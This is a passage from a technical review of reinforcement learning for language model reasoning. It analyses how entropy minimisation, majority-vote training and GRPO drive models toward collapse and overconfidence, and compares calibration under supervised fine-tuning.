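The results also depend on the model family. Spurious rewards often failed on Llama and OLMo models, just as entropy minimisation did little for Llama. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, link such conflicting findings in reinforcement learning to how well a model already fits the task. On this view, a model that can solve the problems but often doesn't will respond to many kinds of training, including some that supply no information about the answers.

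*One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports gains on a decontaminated model, so memorised test problems are unlikely to explain them. The gains could still come from correcting a poor default way of answering, which a freshly pretrained model could easily have. Testing the same model with a few worked examples in its prompt, and separately after ten steps of training that raises its entropy, would help to distinguish the possible causes.

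## How entropy minimisation strengthens wrong answers

When Gao and colleagues trained a model on a single prompt, its accuracy peaked after about ten steps and then declined while its entropy kept falling. Longer experiments on more problems show a more severe version of this pattern, with some models ending up much worse than they were before training. This happens partly because rewarding confidence moves probability toward the answer a model already favours, even if that answer is wrong. It also happens because all questions share the same parameters, so training on one question can change the answers to others.

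### How a majority vote moves probability

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) rewards a model for giving its own most common answer. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program extracts the final answer from each. Every solution that ends in the most common answer earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. Researchers call the most common answer the majority answer, even when fewer than half of the solutions end in it.

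He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this training leads. They start from a standard objective in reinforcement learning: the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the earlier distribution, with a number *β* setting the size of the penalty. The best distribution under this objective multiplies each solution's earlier probability by *e*^(reward/*β*) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the majority answer had probability *p* before the update, its new probability is

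$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). Each full update multiplies the odds by *e*^(1/*β*), whether or not the answer is right. The probabilities of all the other answers shrink by a common factor, so a right answer in second place loses the same fraction of its probability as a careless mistake.

He and colleagues prove that repeated updates drive *p* to 1. As *p* approaches 1, the total probability of the other answers shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each update, which is *e*^(−1/*β*) if every update reaches the optimum. The proof assumes that the majority answer stays the same in every round of voting. It also assumes that each update covers at least some minimum fraction of the distance to the optimum, since a real training step goes only part of the way.

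The penalty in the derivation is relative to the latest version of the model, so it never pulls the model back to its starting point. A penalty tied to the original model would stop *p* at its value after the first full update. In practice this would hardly matter, because the first full update would already take *p* almost to 1. He et al. tested a penalty with *β* = 0.005, for which *e*^(1/*β*) is about 10⁸⁷.

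In a test of the assumption that the majority stays stable, a model was trained separately on each of four mathematics problems, with 1,024 solutions per vote. The majority answer never changed in 50 steps, and its share, initially between 7% and 15%, rose to at least 98.5%. Ordinary training uses far fewer solutions, often eight, which makes the vote less predictable. On question 1 of the two-question example, where the leading wrong answer is only 5 points ahead of the right one, a vote among eight samples with ties broken at random would pick the right answer about 36% of the time and the leading wrong answer about 47%. The most common answer still gains on average, but chance results in early votes can move training toward a different one.

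The argument extends to several rewards that involve no voting, such as the probability of the whole response. When a more probable response earns a higher reward, training makes it even more probable, so its reward stays higher than those of other responses. He et al. sketch a proof of this extension and support it with experiments.

### Three updates on two questions

With *β* = 1, each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by *e*, or about 2.72. Suppose the majority answer is always the model's most probable answer. In the two-question example, that answer is wrong for question 1 and right for question 2.

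| Full updates | Question 1: top answer (wrong) | Question 1: right answer | Question 2: top answer (right) | Accuracy of sampled answers | Mean probability of top answer | Mean log loss on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 60% | 47.5% | 50% | 0.78 |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 80% | 50.5% | 72% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 92% | 50.8% | 87% | 1.20 |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 97% | 50.4% | 95% | 1.62 |
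| Limit | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% | Infinite |

Accuracy rises at first because the right answer to question 2 gains 20 points in the first update, while the right answer to question 1 loses 14. By the third update, the right answer to question 2 has little left to gain. It adds 5 points while the right answer to question 1 loses 6, so accuracy starts to fall. The model's most likely answer to each question never changes, so its accuracy under greedy decoding stays at 50%.

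Confidence here is the mean probability the model gives its top answer. At the start, confidence and the accuracy of the top answers are both 50%. After three updates, confidence has risen to 95% but accuracy is still 50%, so the model has become overconfident by 45 percentage points.

The log loss on the right answers roughly doubles, almost entirely because the probability of the right answer to question 1 falls from more than one in three to one in twenty-five. A developer who tracked only accuracy would see a gain of about three points and miss this damage. If the developer later tried to correct the model on question 1 by rewarding right answers, ordinary sampling would seldom produce one.

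Confidence also becomes less useful for finding errors. The right top answer starts with 20 points more confidence than the wrong one and ends with less than 4 points more, a gap that would take many samples to detect. In the limit both answers have 100% confidence, so confidence can't distinguish them. Before that, anyone who knew the number of updates could recover the original confidence by dividing the odds by *e* once per update, but real training doesn't apply the same factor to every question. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training with little human feedback, warns against treating token entropy or the probability of a response as a probability of being correct without further calibration.

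If the answers to each question changed independently in this way, sampled answers would become as accurate as the model's original majority answers. For most models that would be an improvement, because a majority vote is usually right more often than a single sample. Sharpening alone should therefore make a model confident and modestly more accurate, but in experiments accuracy has been both higher and lower than this would predict.

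### Early gains, then collapse

The closest test of the theory comes from training on one problem at a time. He et al. trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on each of 25 problems from MATH500, rewarding responses for their average log-probability per token. They compared each copy's greedy answers before and after training. In 22 cases, training only made the model more certain of its initial answer, right or wrong. Of the three answers that changed, two became right and one became wrong. In the two cases that became right, the response with the highest reward was usually correct even while greedy decoding still produced a wrong answer.

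Training on many problems gave larger gains and much larger losses. He and colleagues used majority votes to train the same model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, then tested it on three sets of contest problems. Early in training, the model matched or beat a copy trained on correct answers. Later, its accuracy fell while the reward from voting kept rising. The average reward is the share of solutions that give the most common answer, so it measures the model's mean confidence by agreement. The widening gap between reward and accuracy therefore shows that the model grew more overconfident.

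He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty and the number of solutions per problem, using majority votes and four other rewards based on certainty. Nearly every run eventually got worse. Even with the most stable combination of settings, the model collapsed at about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems. The penalty of 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps in the majority-vote runs.

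Drawing more solutions per problem made training collapse sooner. A vote among 32 solutions identifies the model's most likely answer more reliably than a vote among eight, but it also reinforces that answer more consistently. Training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 solutions and within 220 steps with 16, while training with eight stayed stable for a full pass through the data.

Models differed greatly in how long they stayed stable. The base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B had collapsed by step 200, but a version tuned on the output of a reasoning model stayed stable for the whole run. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40. Greater size did not help, as Qwen3-1.7B-Base remained stable much longer than Qwen3-4B-Base.

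He et al. propose testing base models by how long they take to collapse. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from reinforcement learning on correct answers, and the test used less than a fifth of the tokens that this training did. The test requires correct answers, although they present it as needing none. They define collapse as the point where the reward from voting matches a reward based on correct answers for fewer than 1% of solutions.

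The collapse is severe under their definition. The two rewards match for every solution when the majority answer to a problem is right, so they can disagree on more than 99% of solutions only if the majority answer is wrong on almost every problem. Sharpening could produce this only if almost all the original majority answers were wrong. In another test, He and colleagues fixed the rewards from one initial round of voting and made 1,024 updates on them. Agreement reached 100%, as the theory predicts, but accuracy on all three contest sets fell to zero, which the sharpening of separate questions cannot explain.

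### Short answers, repetition and missing checks

A model can lower its entropy in ways unrelated to solving problems, and these vary with the reward. When He and colleagues rewarded the probability of the whole response, answers became too short, because shorter responses tend to have higher probability. Averaging the reward over tokens removed that incentive, but the model then padded its responses with repeated text, which is easy to predict and so lowers the average entropy.

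Majority votes and a reward called self-certainty failed more gradually. Majority votes depend only on final answers, so repeating a phrase earns nothing. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use self-certainty as the only reward in their method, Intuitor. It measures how far the model's distribution over tokens is from a uniform one:

$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{TV}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\bigl(V\,p_{t,j}\bigr)$$

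where *T* is the number of tokens in the response, *V* is the size of the vocabulary and *p*ₜ,ⱼ is the probability of token *j* at position *t*. The value is zero if all tokens are equally likely. Entropy weights each token by its probability, whereas self-certainty weights them all equally, so it depends heavily on how little probability the unlikely tokens receive.

Intuitor's first results were promising. After training on 7,500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B improved from 54.4% to 61.2% on MATH500, compared with 63.6% after training on correct answers. On the LiveCodeBench coding test, its score rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training on correct mathematics answers lowered it to 8.5%.

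Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, followed the same base model through 80 steps of training with self-certainty. Its MATH500 accuracy rose from 52.4% to 58.3% at step 20, then fell to 45.4% at step 80. Two rewards based on entropy did worse on this model. Training with them broke down before step 40, with sudden drops in response length.

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the model's MATH500 responses by whether the answer was right and whether it appeared in the required format. By step 20, responses in the wrong format had fallen from 67 to 3, while right answers in any format had gone from 291 to 289. The model had become better at presenting its answers but not at mathematics. By step 40, the number of right answers had dropped to 261. (The paper's summary column gives 235, which is the number of wrong answers in its breakdown.) These counts support the suspicion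 that much of the early gain from entropy training comes from correcting a poor default way of answering.

They attribute the later decline to the model checking its work less. Words such as "but", "wait" and "check" tend to appear where the next token is uncertain, so training that lowers entropy makes them rarer. In Qwen3-1.7B, their frequency fell by more than a third over 80 steps of training with self-certainty.

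Qwen3-1.7B was given the problem of finding the remainder after dividing a tenth-degree polynomial by *x*² − 1. Before training, it found the right answer, −13*x* + 3, but kept rechecking it until the response reached its length limit, without presenting a final answer. After 80 steps of training to reduce token entropy, the model set up the problem correctly, but made a mistake in adding the *x* terms and gave −5*x* + 3 without checking. A moderate reduction in entropy could have helped on the first attempt by making the model stop sooner. Further reduction removed the checks that might have caught the addition error.

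Not every model declined within 80 steps. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model specialised in mathematics improved from 53.2% to 67.0% on MATH500 with self-certainty, and was still improving at the last measurement. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its stronger knowledge of mathematics. In contrast, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B declined from the start, falling from 63.6% to 49.6%.

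Zhang et al. argue that a model needs high initial entropy to benefit from entropy minimisation. When they blended the base model's parameters with those of the instruction-tuned model, the gains largely disappeared once the instruction-tuned share reached 20%. He et al. object that the base models in their tests had higher entropy than the fine-tuned versions, yet collapsed sooner. Both findings can be true, because a high-entropy model has more to gain from a little sharpening, but its answers are also easier to push in the wrong direction.

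### Why training on more problems can be worse

The number of training problems affected whether the model collapsed. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training did not cause collapse with 32 or 128 problems, but consistently did with 512 or more. When they repeated the three smallest settings (32, 128 and 512) with three random seeds, the runs with 32 problems never collapsed and the runs with 512 always did.

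The small runs avoided collapse even though the model became almost certain of its answers. With 32 problems, it soon gave the same answer to each training problem almost every time, yet its accuracy on those problems stayed high. Extreme confidence on a few problems therefore does not necessarily make the model's answers to others worse.

He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set of problems changes the model only locally, while training on a large set shifts its general behaviour. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the training problems, was about twice as large with 512 problems as with 32. This difference fits their suggestion but doesn't explain why only one of the two runs collapsed.

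Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this more specifically through the parameters that problems share. In Ding's model, *N* problems each have two possible answers, "+" and "−". Let *z*ᵢ be the log odds that the learner answers "+" on problem *i*. Part of *z*ᵢ belongs to that problem alone, and part comes from a parameter that shifts the log odds for all problems in the same direction. In a language model, the shared part might be a preference for short answers or for a particular number.

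With three samples per vote, the average push on a problem is *F* = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), where *p* is the probability of "+". The push favours whichever answer is ahead. During training, the log odds change at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

where *η* is the step size, *λ* is the strength of the coupling between problems and ⟨*F*⟩ is the average push over all of them. The first term sharpens each problem separately. It becomes weaker as *N* grows, because each problem receives a smaller share of the training. The second term moves all problems together and doesn't weaken with *N*.

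If half the problems lean toward "+" and half toward "−", the pushes cancel and the second term is zero. Random sampling soon creates a slight imbalance. The imbalance grows as long as the problems are undecided, meaning that "+" has a probability between about 21% and 79%. With few problems, each one settles on its own answer before the imbalance becomes large. With many, they stay undecided for longer, and the shared push can bring them all to the same answer. Ding estimates the number of problems at which this happens:

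$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\bigl[F^{*}/F(a)\bigr]}$$

where *δ* is the size of the early imbalance, *F*\* is the largest value that *F* can take and *a* is the initial distance of the log odds from zero. Stronger coupling lowers the threshold. Greater initial confidence raises it, and problems that start outside the undecided range do not collapse in this simplified setting.

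Ding's simulations reproduce the failure. At the start of a typical run, the learner gave its most probable answers 62% probability, but 80% of them were right, so it was underconfident. In runs above the threshold, the self-assessed reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, because the learner gave the same answer to every problem and that answer was right for half of them. Its ECE by agreement would then be about 0.50. With fewer problems and otherwise identical settings, the learner became just as confident without losing accuracy.

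One simulated threshold was 536 problems, close to the size at which He and colleagues saw collapse. The match is weak evidence, because changing only the strength of the coupling moved the threshold between 60 and 5,750 problems, and no one has measured that coupling in the models that collapsed.

A better test used a small neural network trained to decide whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. Ding built one version whose structure cancels any shift common to all inputs, and it never collapsed. When he restored a shared shift, collapse returned and became more frequent as the shift grew stronger. This is good evidence that a shared shift can cause collapse, at least in a simple task.

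Predicting when collapse will happen is harder. Forecasts based on the coupling measured in the untrained network ranked risky runs above safe ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.87, but underestimated how often collapse would occur. One network that the theory placed almost entirely outside the region where it predicts collapse still collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

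He tested a remedy, a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced across problems. In the network, the bonus prevented one obvious symptom of collapse, giving the same answer to every problem, but accuracy still fell to chance. The model instead gave confident, balanced answers that had nothing to do with the digits' sums.

### Gains from training on wrong answers

Shared parameters can also let training on some problems improve accuracy on others. He et al. selected 32 problems for which the model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of 64 votes, then trained the model on its own votes. In the first few steps, one or two of the votes happened to be right. After 100 steps none were, and the model was approaching complete agreement on its wrong answers. Yet its accuracy on the AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 contests improved.

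Training probably changed behaviours that matter on every problem, such as finishing a solution and stating the answer in the required format, since the model could hardly have learned correct mathematics from 32 wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues' response counts support this explanation. The gain in accuracy came with severe overconfidence on the training problems, where confidence by agreement was near 100% and accuracy was zero.

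A smaller experiment gave similar results. He and colleagues trained separate copies of the model on six problems for which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong. On two other problems, the greedy answer changed from wrong to right. The answers to the same two problems had also become right in the earlier single-problem runs, so He and colleagues already had reason to expect sharpening to help on them. The experiment shows that training on a wrongly answered problem can improve answers to other problems, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

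Training on majority votes can raise a model's accuracy above the limit that the theory sets for separate questions. With 1,024 votes per problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers on AIME 2024 were right 50.8% of the time. After TTRL on the same 30 problems, without their answers, its single samples were right 68.1% of the time. For a smaller model in the series, the figures were 37.3% and 48.9%. Some majority answers must therefore have changed from wrong to right, whereas the theorem assumes a stable majority. The larger model's gain is equivalent to about five problems, and memorised solutions could account for some of it.

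He et al. conclude that majority-vote training is safest when used on a small set of problems that a developer wants solved, rather than as a general method of improving a model. When they trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy rose and levelled off without collapsing. A small set protects the model's general ability, but the model can still make confident errors. If the majority answer to a problem stays wrong, training removes the disagreement between samples that could have warned the user.

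A model can also be trained without being given correct answers or rewarded for its own confidence. He et al. gave two Qwen3 base models 4,000 arithmetic puzzles, each requiring an expression that combines given numbers to equal a target. The model checked each expression in a separate step, and the result of that check served as the reward. Accuracy rose higher than with a reward based on entropy. Around step 200, the checks became less reliable as the model produced expressions that it wrongly accepted. The checks later recovered, and true performance kept improving. The method depended on the model's ability to follow checking instructions. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of two prompts, whereas its instruction-tuned version succeeded with both. These puzzles suit the method because checking an expression is much easier than finding one. Many factual questions lack this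 advantage, since a model that hasn't learned a date has no easier way to check it.

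## Overconfidence from rewards for correct answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer, so a wrong answer gets no reward even if it is common. This avoids the main weakness of majority votes. The reward doesn't depend on the model's entropy or confidence, but entropy usually still falls during training, and the model often becomes more confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

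### How GRPO turns right answers into updates

The experiments in this section use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely adopted algorithm for RLVR. For each question, the model writes a group of responses, often eight or sixteen. A program gives each response a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group to calculate the response's advantage:

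$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where *r*ᵢ is the reward for response *i*, *r̄* is the group's average reward and *σ* is its standard deviation. If two of eight responses are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update.

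Every token in a response shares the response's advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. To keep the steps small, GRPO maximises a clipped objective, which for one token is

$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A\bigr)$$

where *ρ* is the token's new probability divided by its old one. With the common setting of 0.2 for both limits, raising a token in a right response from 10% to 12% improves the objective, but raising it further on the same batch does not.

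### Many best solutions, not one

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that overconfidence follows from the objective itself. For a single question *x*, expected accuracy is the total probability of the right responses, *Y*⁺:

$$J_{\text{acc}} = \sum_{y\in Y^+}\pi(y\mid x)$$

Expected accuracy is linear in the probabilities of the responses. Moving one percentage point of probability from a wrong response to a right one always adds one point of expected accuracy, however certain the model already is. Expected accuracy therefore reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of possible distributions, where a single right response has a probability of 100%.

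Ma and colleagues also claim that every optimal solution has this form unless the objective includes an entropy term. This stronger claim is wrong because, as their own appendix shows, any distribution that covers only right responses has an expected accuracy of 1. If a problem has two right solutions, a model that gives each with 50% probability gets the same reward as one that always gives the first, even though its entropy is 1 bit instead of zero.

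A model at the optimum isn't overconfident on that question either. All its samples are right, so 100% agreement between them matches its accuracy. If it spread its probability evenly over 1,000 right solutions, each would have a sequence probability of 0.1%, and the model would look severely underconfident by that measure. The objective's linearity on a single question therefore doesn't explain why probability concentrates more than it requires, or how the model also becomes certain on questions it gets wrong.

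### Why probability concentrates anyway

The concentration comes partly from the way gradient steps work. If each response had its own score *z* before softmax, the gradient of expected accuracy would be

$$\frac{\partial J_{\text{acc}}}{\partial z_y} = \pi(y\mid x)\,\bigl(R(y) - J_{\text{acc}}\bigr)$$

where *R*(*y*) is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. Two right responses earn the same reward, but the more probable one gets the larger step. In large groups, dividing by *σ* changes the size of the steps on a question but not their direction.

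Suppose two right responses start with probabilities of 40% and 20%, and a wrong one starts with 40%. If training follows this gradient in small steps, the right responses are at 88% and 11% when accuracy reaches 99%. Their ratio has grown from 2:1 to 8:1, and the entropy is 0.58 bits. With the original ratio, the entropy at the same accuracy would be 0.99 bits. The idealised full update from the analysis of majority votes would have kept the 2:1 ratio, because it multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded responses by the same factor.

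*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the same mechanism for tokens. Likely tokens appear more often in the samples, so a positive advantage usually raises the probability of a token that was already likely, and a negative advantage usually lowers the probability of such a token, which spreads probability over the alternatives. Jin and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once using only the tokens from correct responses and once using only those from wrong responses.

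| Training | Token entropy at the end | Accuracy on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.4% |
| GRPO | 0.02 | 45.0% |
| Right responses only | 0.01 | 42.3% |
| Wrong responses only | 0.88 | 42.7% |
| GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit | 0.54 | 44.0% |
| GRPO with entropy held near its starting level | 0.31 | 45.4% |

Both one-sided runs more than doubled the model's accuracy, but entropy collapsed only in the run on correct responses. The large accuracy gain from GRPO therefore doesn't depend on lower entropy, even though the two usually occur together.

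Clipping leaves likely tokens more room to rise than rare ones, because its upper limit is a multiple of a token's old probability. In one batch, a limit of 1.2 lets a token rise from 80% to 96%, but only from 1% to 1.2%. Raising the limit to 1.28 gave rare tokens in correct responses more room to rise. By contrast, under the standard limits, splitting each batch of responses across four successive updates instead of making one reduced final entropy from 0.12 to 0.02 and raised accuracy by less than a point.

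### How certainty spreads to wrong answers

Ma and colleagues use continuity to explain confident errors. A model's scores change smoothly with its input, so a model that is almost certain of its answer to a training question will also be almost certain of the same answer to sufficiently similar questions. But the right answer can change abruptly, for example when someone alters one number in a problem, so the model can be almost certain of a wrong answer. This argument shows that confident errors can occur, but not how often, because it doesn't establish how similar the questions have to be.

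The linearity of expected reward explains overconfidence more directly when a model can't tell questions apart. Suppose it recognises a type of question for which answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%, but can't tell which case it faces. If it answers A with probability *p* and B otherwise, its expected reward is 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*), or 0.3 + 0.4*p*. This is highest at *p* = 1, so the optimal model is overconfident, giving A with 100% confidence when A is right only 70% of the time.

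GRPO also does not correct a model's most consistent errors. If all eight responses to a question give the same wrong answer, their advantages are zero, so that group does not make the answer less likely. Training on other questions can still make the model more confident in that answer, because all questions share the same parameters. Jin and colleagues found indirect evidence of this effect. After mathematics training, the model's entropy had fallen even on instruction-following tasks, though less than on mathematics. They measured entropy in predicting the text of the prompts, not the model's answers.

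Dividing by the standard deviation can directly cause overconfidence when a model learns to forecast random events. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that GRPO with this division overestimates the advantage of overconfident forecasts, whereas forecasts were calibrated without it. Suppose an event happens 80% of the time and every response in a group states a probability close to 80%. Under the Brier score, a small increase in the stated probability improves the score by about 0.4 times the increase if the event happens and worsens it by about 1.6 times the increase if it doesn't. These effects cancel on average, since 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.2 × 1.6.

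All the responses in a group are scored against the same outcome, so the spread of their scores is proportional to the rate for that outcome. Dividing by the spread makes the rates for the two outcomes equal in size. The average push is then proportional to 0.8 − 0.2, which is positive, so the forecasts rise above 80%. *AlphaBet* (2026), a study of forecasting agents, omits the division for this reason.

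The bias is different when rewards depend only on whether an answer is right. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that GRPO overestimates the advantage of right responses to very easy questions when the group contains both right and wrong responses. Such groups are uncommon, since at a success rate of 99%, only about 8% of groups of eight responses contain a wrong one.

### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

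A developer might try to prevent overconfidence by adding a calibration term to the objective. Ma and colleagues argue that this term works against accuracy. They give each response *y* a confidence value *φ*(*y*) and define the model's confidence as the average of these values, weighted by the probability of each response. Their result has two stated premises:

- The model is overconfident, meaning that this average exceeds its accuracy.
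- Confidence and correctness are positively related, meaning that right responses tend to have higher confidence values than wrong ones.

An overconfident model can lower its average confidence by shifting probability toward responses with low confidence values. By the second premise, those responses are more often wrong, so accuracy falls. Formally, the gradients for accuracy and calibration have a negative inner product:

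$$\langle\nabla J_{\text{acc}},\nabla J_{\text{cal}}\rangle_{F^{-1}} = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,\varphi) < 0$$

Here *ℓ* is the calibration loss and *c* is the average confidence. The inner product uses the Fisher metric, which measures parameter changes by their effect on the model's probabilities. The derivative is positive by the first premise, and the covariance is positive by the second.

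The derivation also treats accuracy as a fixed target in the calibration loss, although training changes it. Suppose half the responses are right, and the model's confidence is 90% for right responses and 80% for wrong ones. Average confidence is 85%, so the model is overconfident by 35 points. If training raises accuracy to 60%, average confidence rises only to 86%, and the gap narrows to 26 points. As long as each response keeps its confidence value, moving probability from wrong to right responses can't widen the gap, because each point moved adds one point of accuracy and at most one point of average confidence.

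The conflict therefore applies to methods that reduce confidence by changing which responses the model gives. Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, avoids this conflict by training stated confidence separately from the reasoning. Better accuracy helps to calibrate an overconfident model, unless training also raises the confidence of its responses.

### What happened to confidence under GRPO

Ma and colleagues found that rewarding a model for correct answers made it more overconfident. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems for about 120 steps, without a penalty for drifting from the original model. Its average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its positive calibration error (PCE), which is like expected calibration error (ECE) but covers only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The paper's text gives these PCE figures for AIME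 2024, but its results table lists them as averages over five mathematics tests and gives 0.431 and 0.505 for AIME 2024.

| Average over five tests | Token confidence, before | Token confidence, after | Stated confidence, before | Stated confidence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 57.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| PCE | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.363 |
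| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.532 |

ECE fell for both kinds of confidence, probably because accuracy rose by 11 points. It also fell in nine of ten comparisons on two other models, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These results contradict the general claim that RLVR makes calibration worse. The drop in AUROC is stronger evidence of harm. It means that confidence became less useful for picking out wrong answers, and after training, stated confidence was little better than chance at doing so.

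The paper's formula for PCE adds up a subset of the terms in ECE, so PCE can't exceed ECE, yet the reported values after training are 0.362 for PCE and 0.248 for ECE. Ma and colleagues may have averaged PCE over only the answers in overconfident bins, in which case it could rise even as fewer answers fell into those bins. ECE also can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. On AIME 2024, a confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 42.5% imply an ECE of at least 0.55, but the table reports 0.370. The confidence curve and the table must therefore use different scores or samples. Given these discrepancies, the direction of the changes is more trustworthy than their size.

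Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the average log-probability per token. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave right responses higher probabilities than wrong ones. GRPO raised the probabilities of both and narrowed the gap between them. Adding a term that rewarded lower entropy strengthened both effects, while rewarding higher entropy weakened them. Only the entropy term differed between these runs, so they are good evidence that falling entropy contributes to overconfidence.

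However, a narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean a worse ranking. Log-probabilities can't exceed zero, so two groups that both approach zero also approach each other. Jin and colleagues measured neither ECE nor AUROC, so the evidence that ranking gets worse comes mainly from Ma and colleagues.

### Supervised fine-tuning uses a proper score

SFT minimises the log loss, a proper scoring rule, on example answers. For the question type with a 70% chance of answer A, if the examples match that rate, the expected log loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 70%, whereas the expected reward is highest at 100%.

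Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared the two approaches on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already gone through reinforcement learning. They trained copies of it on the same seven question sets for 1,600 steps with SFT, GRPO or DPO. For multiple-choice and other classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label relative to the other labels. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

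| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

GRPO and DPO both reduced ECE from its starting level, and Xie and colleagues attribute the reduction to higher accuracy. Both models were still badly overconfident on classification tasks. Xie and colleagues sorted each model's answers to each task into ten equal groups by confidence. In the second-lowest group on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the GRPO model had an average confidence of 100% but was right 54% of the time. In the same group for the SFT model, average confidence and accuracy were both 61%.

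On TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, GRPO also produced underconfidence. In one group, the model was right 44% of the time but gave "Yes" a probability of only 1%. The reward explains both extremes. If an answer has a 44% chance of being right, always answering "No" earns the most reward, whereas log loss is lowest when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 44%.

Part of SFT's advantage came from its training data, which included the same "Is this answer correct?" task that Xie and colleagues used to measure confidence on open questions, with both right and wrong answers as examples. For those questions, SFT in effect trained the model directly in calibration. The improvement was still useful for deciding when to look up documents, which Xie and colleagues had the model do whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the original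 model's lookup rate only from 25% to 31%, but increased the SFT model's from 2% to 84%.

### When supervised fine-tuning causes overconfidence

Other studies found that SFT damages calibration. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) compared open models before and after instruction tuning, which is SFT on examples of following instructions. The tuned versions were visibly more overconfident on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found worse calibration in every language it tested, including languages unlikely to appear in the tuning data.

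Huang and colleagues attribute the damage to differences between the tuning examples and the test questions. A proper score favours the true probabilities only for the kind of data it is averaged over. They add that fine-tuning makes a model's internal features less varied, which raises a theoretical upper limit on its error with unfamiliar data. A higher limit allows worse calibration but doesn't show that the less varied features caused it.

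Huang and colleagues reduce overconfidence with label smoothing, which changes the training target from 100% on the example's token to about 90%, with the rest spread evenly over the vocabulary. When they tuned Mistral-7B on the OpenHermes instruction set, smoothing cut its ECE on MMLU from 0.071 to 0.014 and left accuracy at 60.2%. Smoothing helped less in small models with large vocabularies. They show that such models are less able to concentrate probability on one token, so they have less overconfidence to correct.

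A mismatch between training and test data can't be the whole explanation, because Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, found overconfidence on test questions from the same dataset as the training examples. They sorted the questions in OpenBookQA, a science test, by whether Llama3-8B could already answer them, then tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. Calibration got worse as the share of known facts grew. When they tuned the model only on known facts, test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising. Accuracy and confidence rose together when they used only unknown facts, and AUROC at step 600 was 0.85, compared with 0.77 for known facts alone.

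The log loss explains this pattern. When a model already gives the right answer, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more certain. Raising the probability of the right answer from 90% to 99% reduces the loss on that example from 0.105 to 0.010. The model then also becomes more certain on test questions that it gets wrong. GRPO, by contrast, stops updating the model on a question once every response in the group is right.

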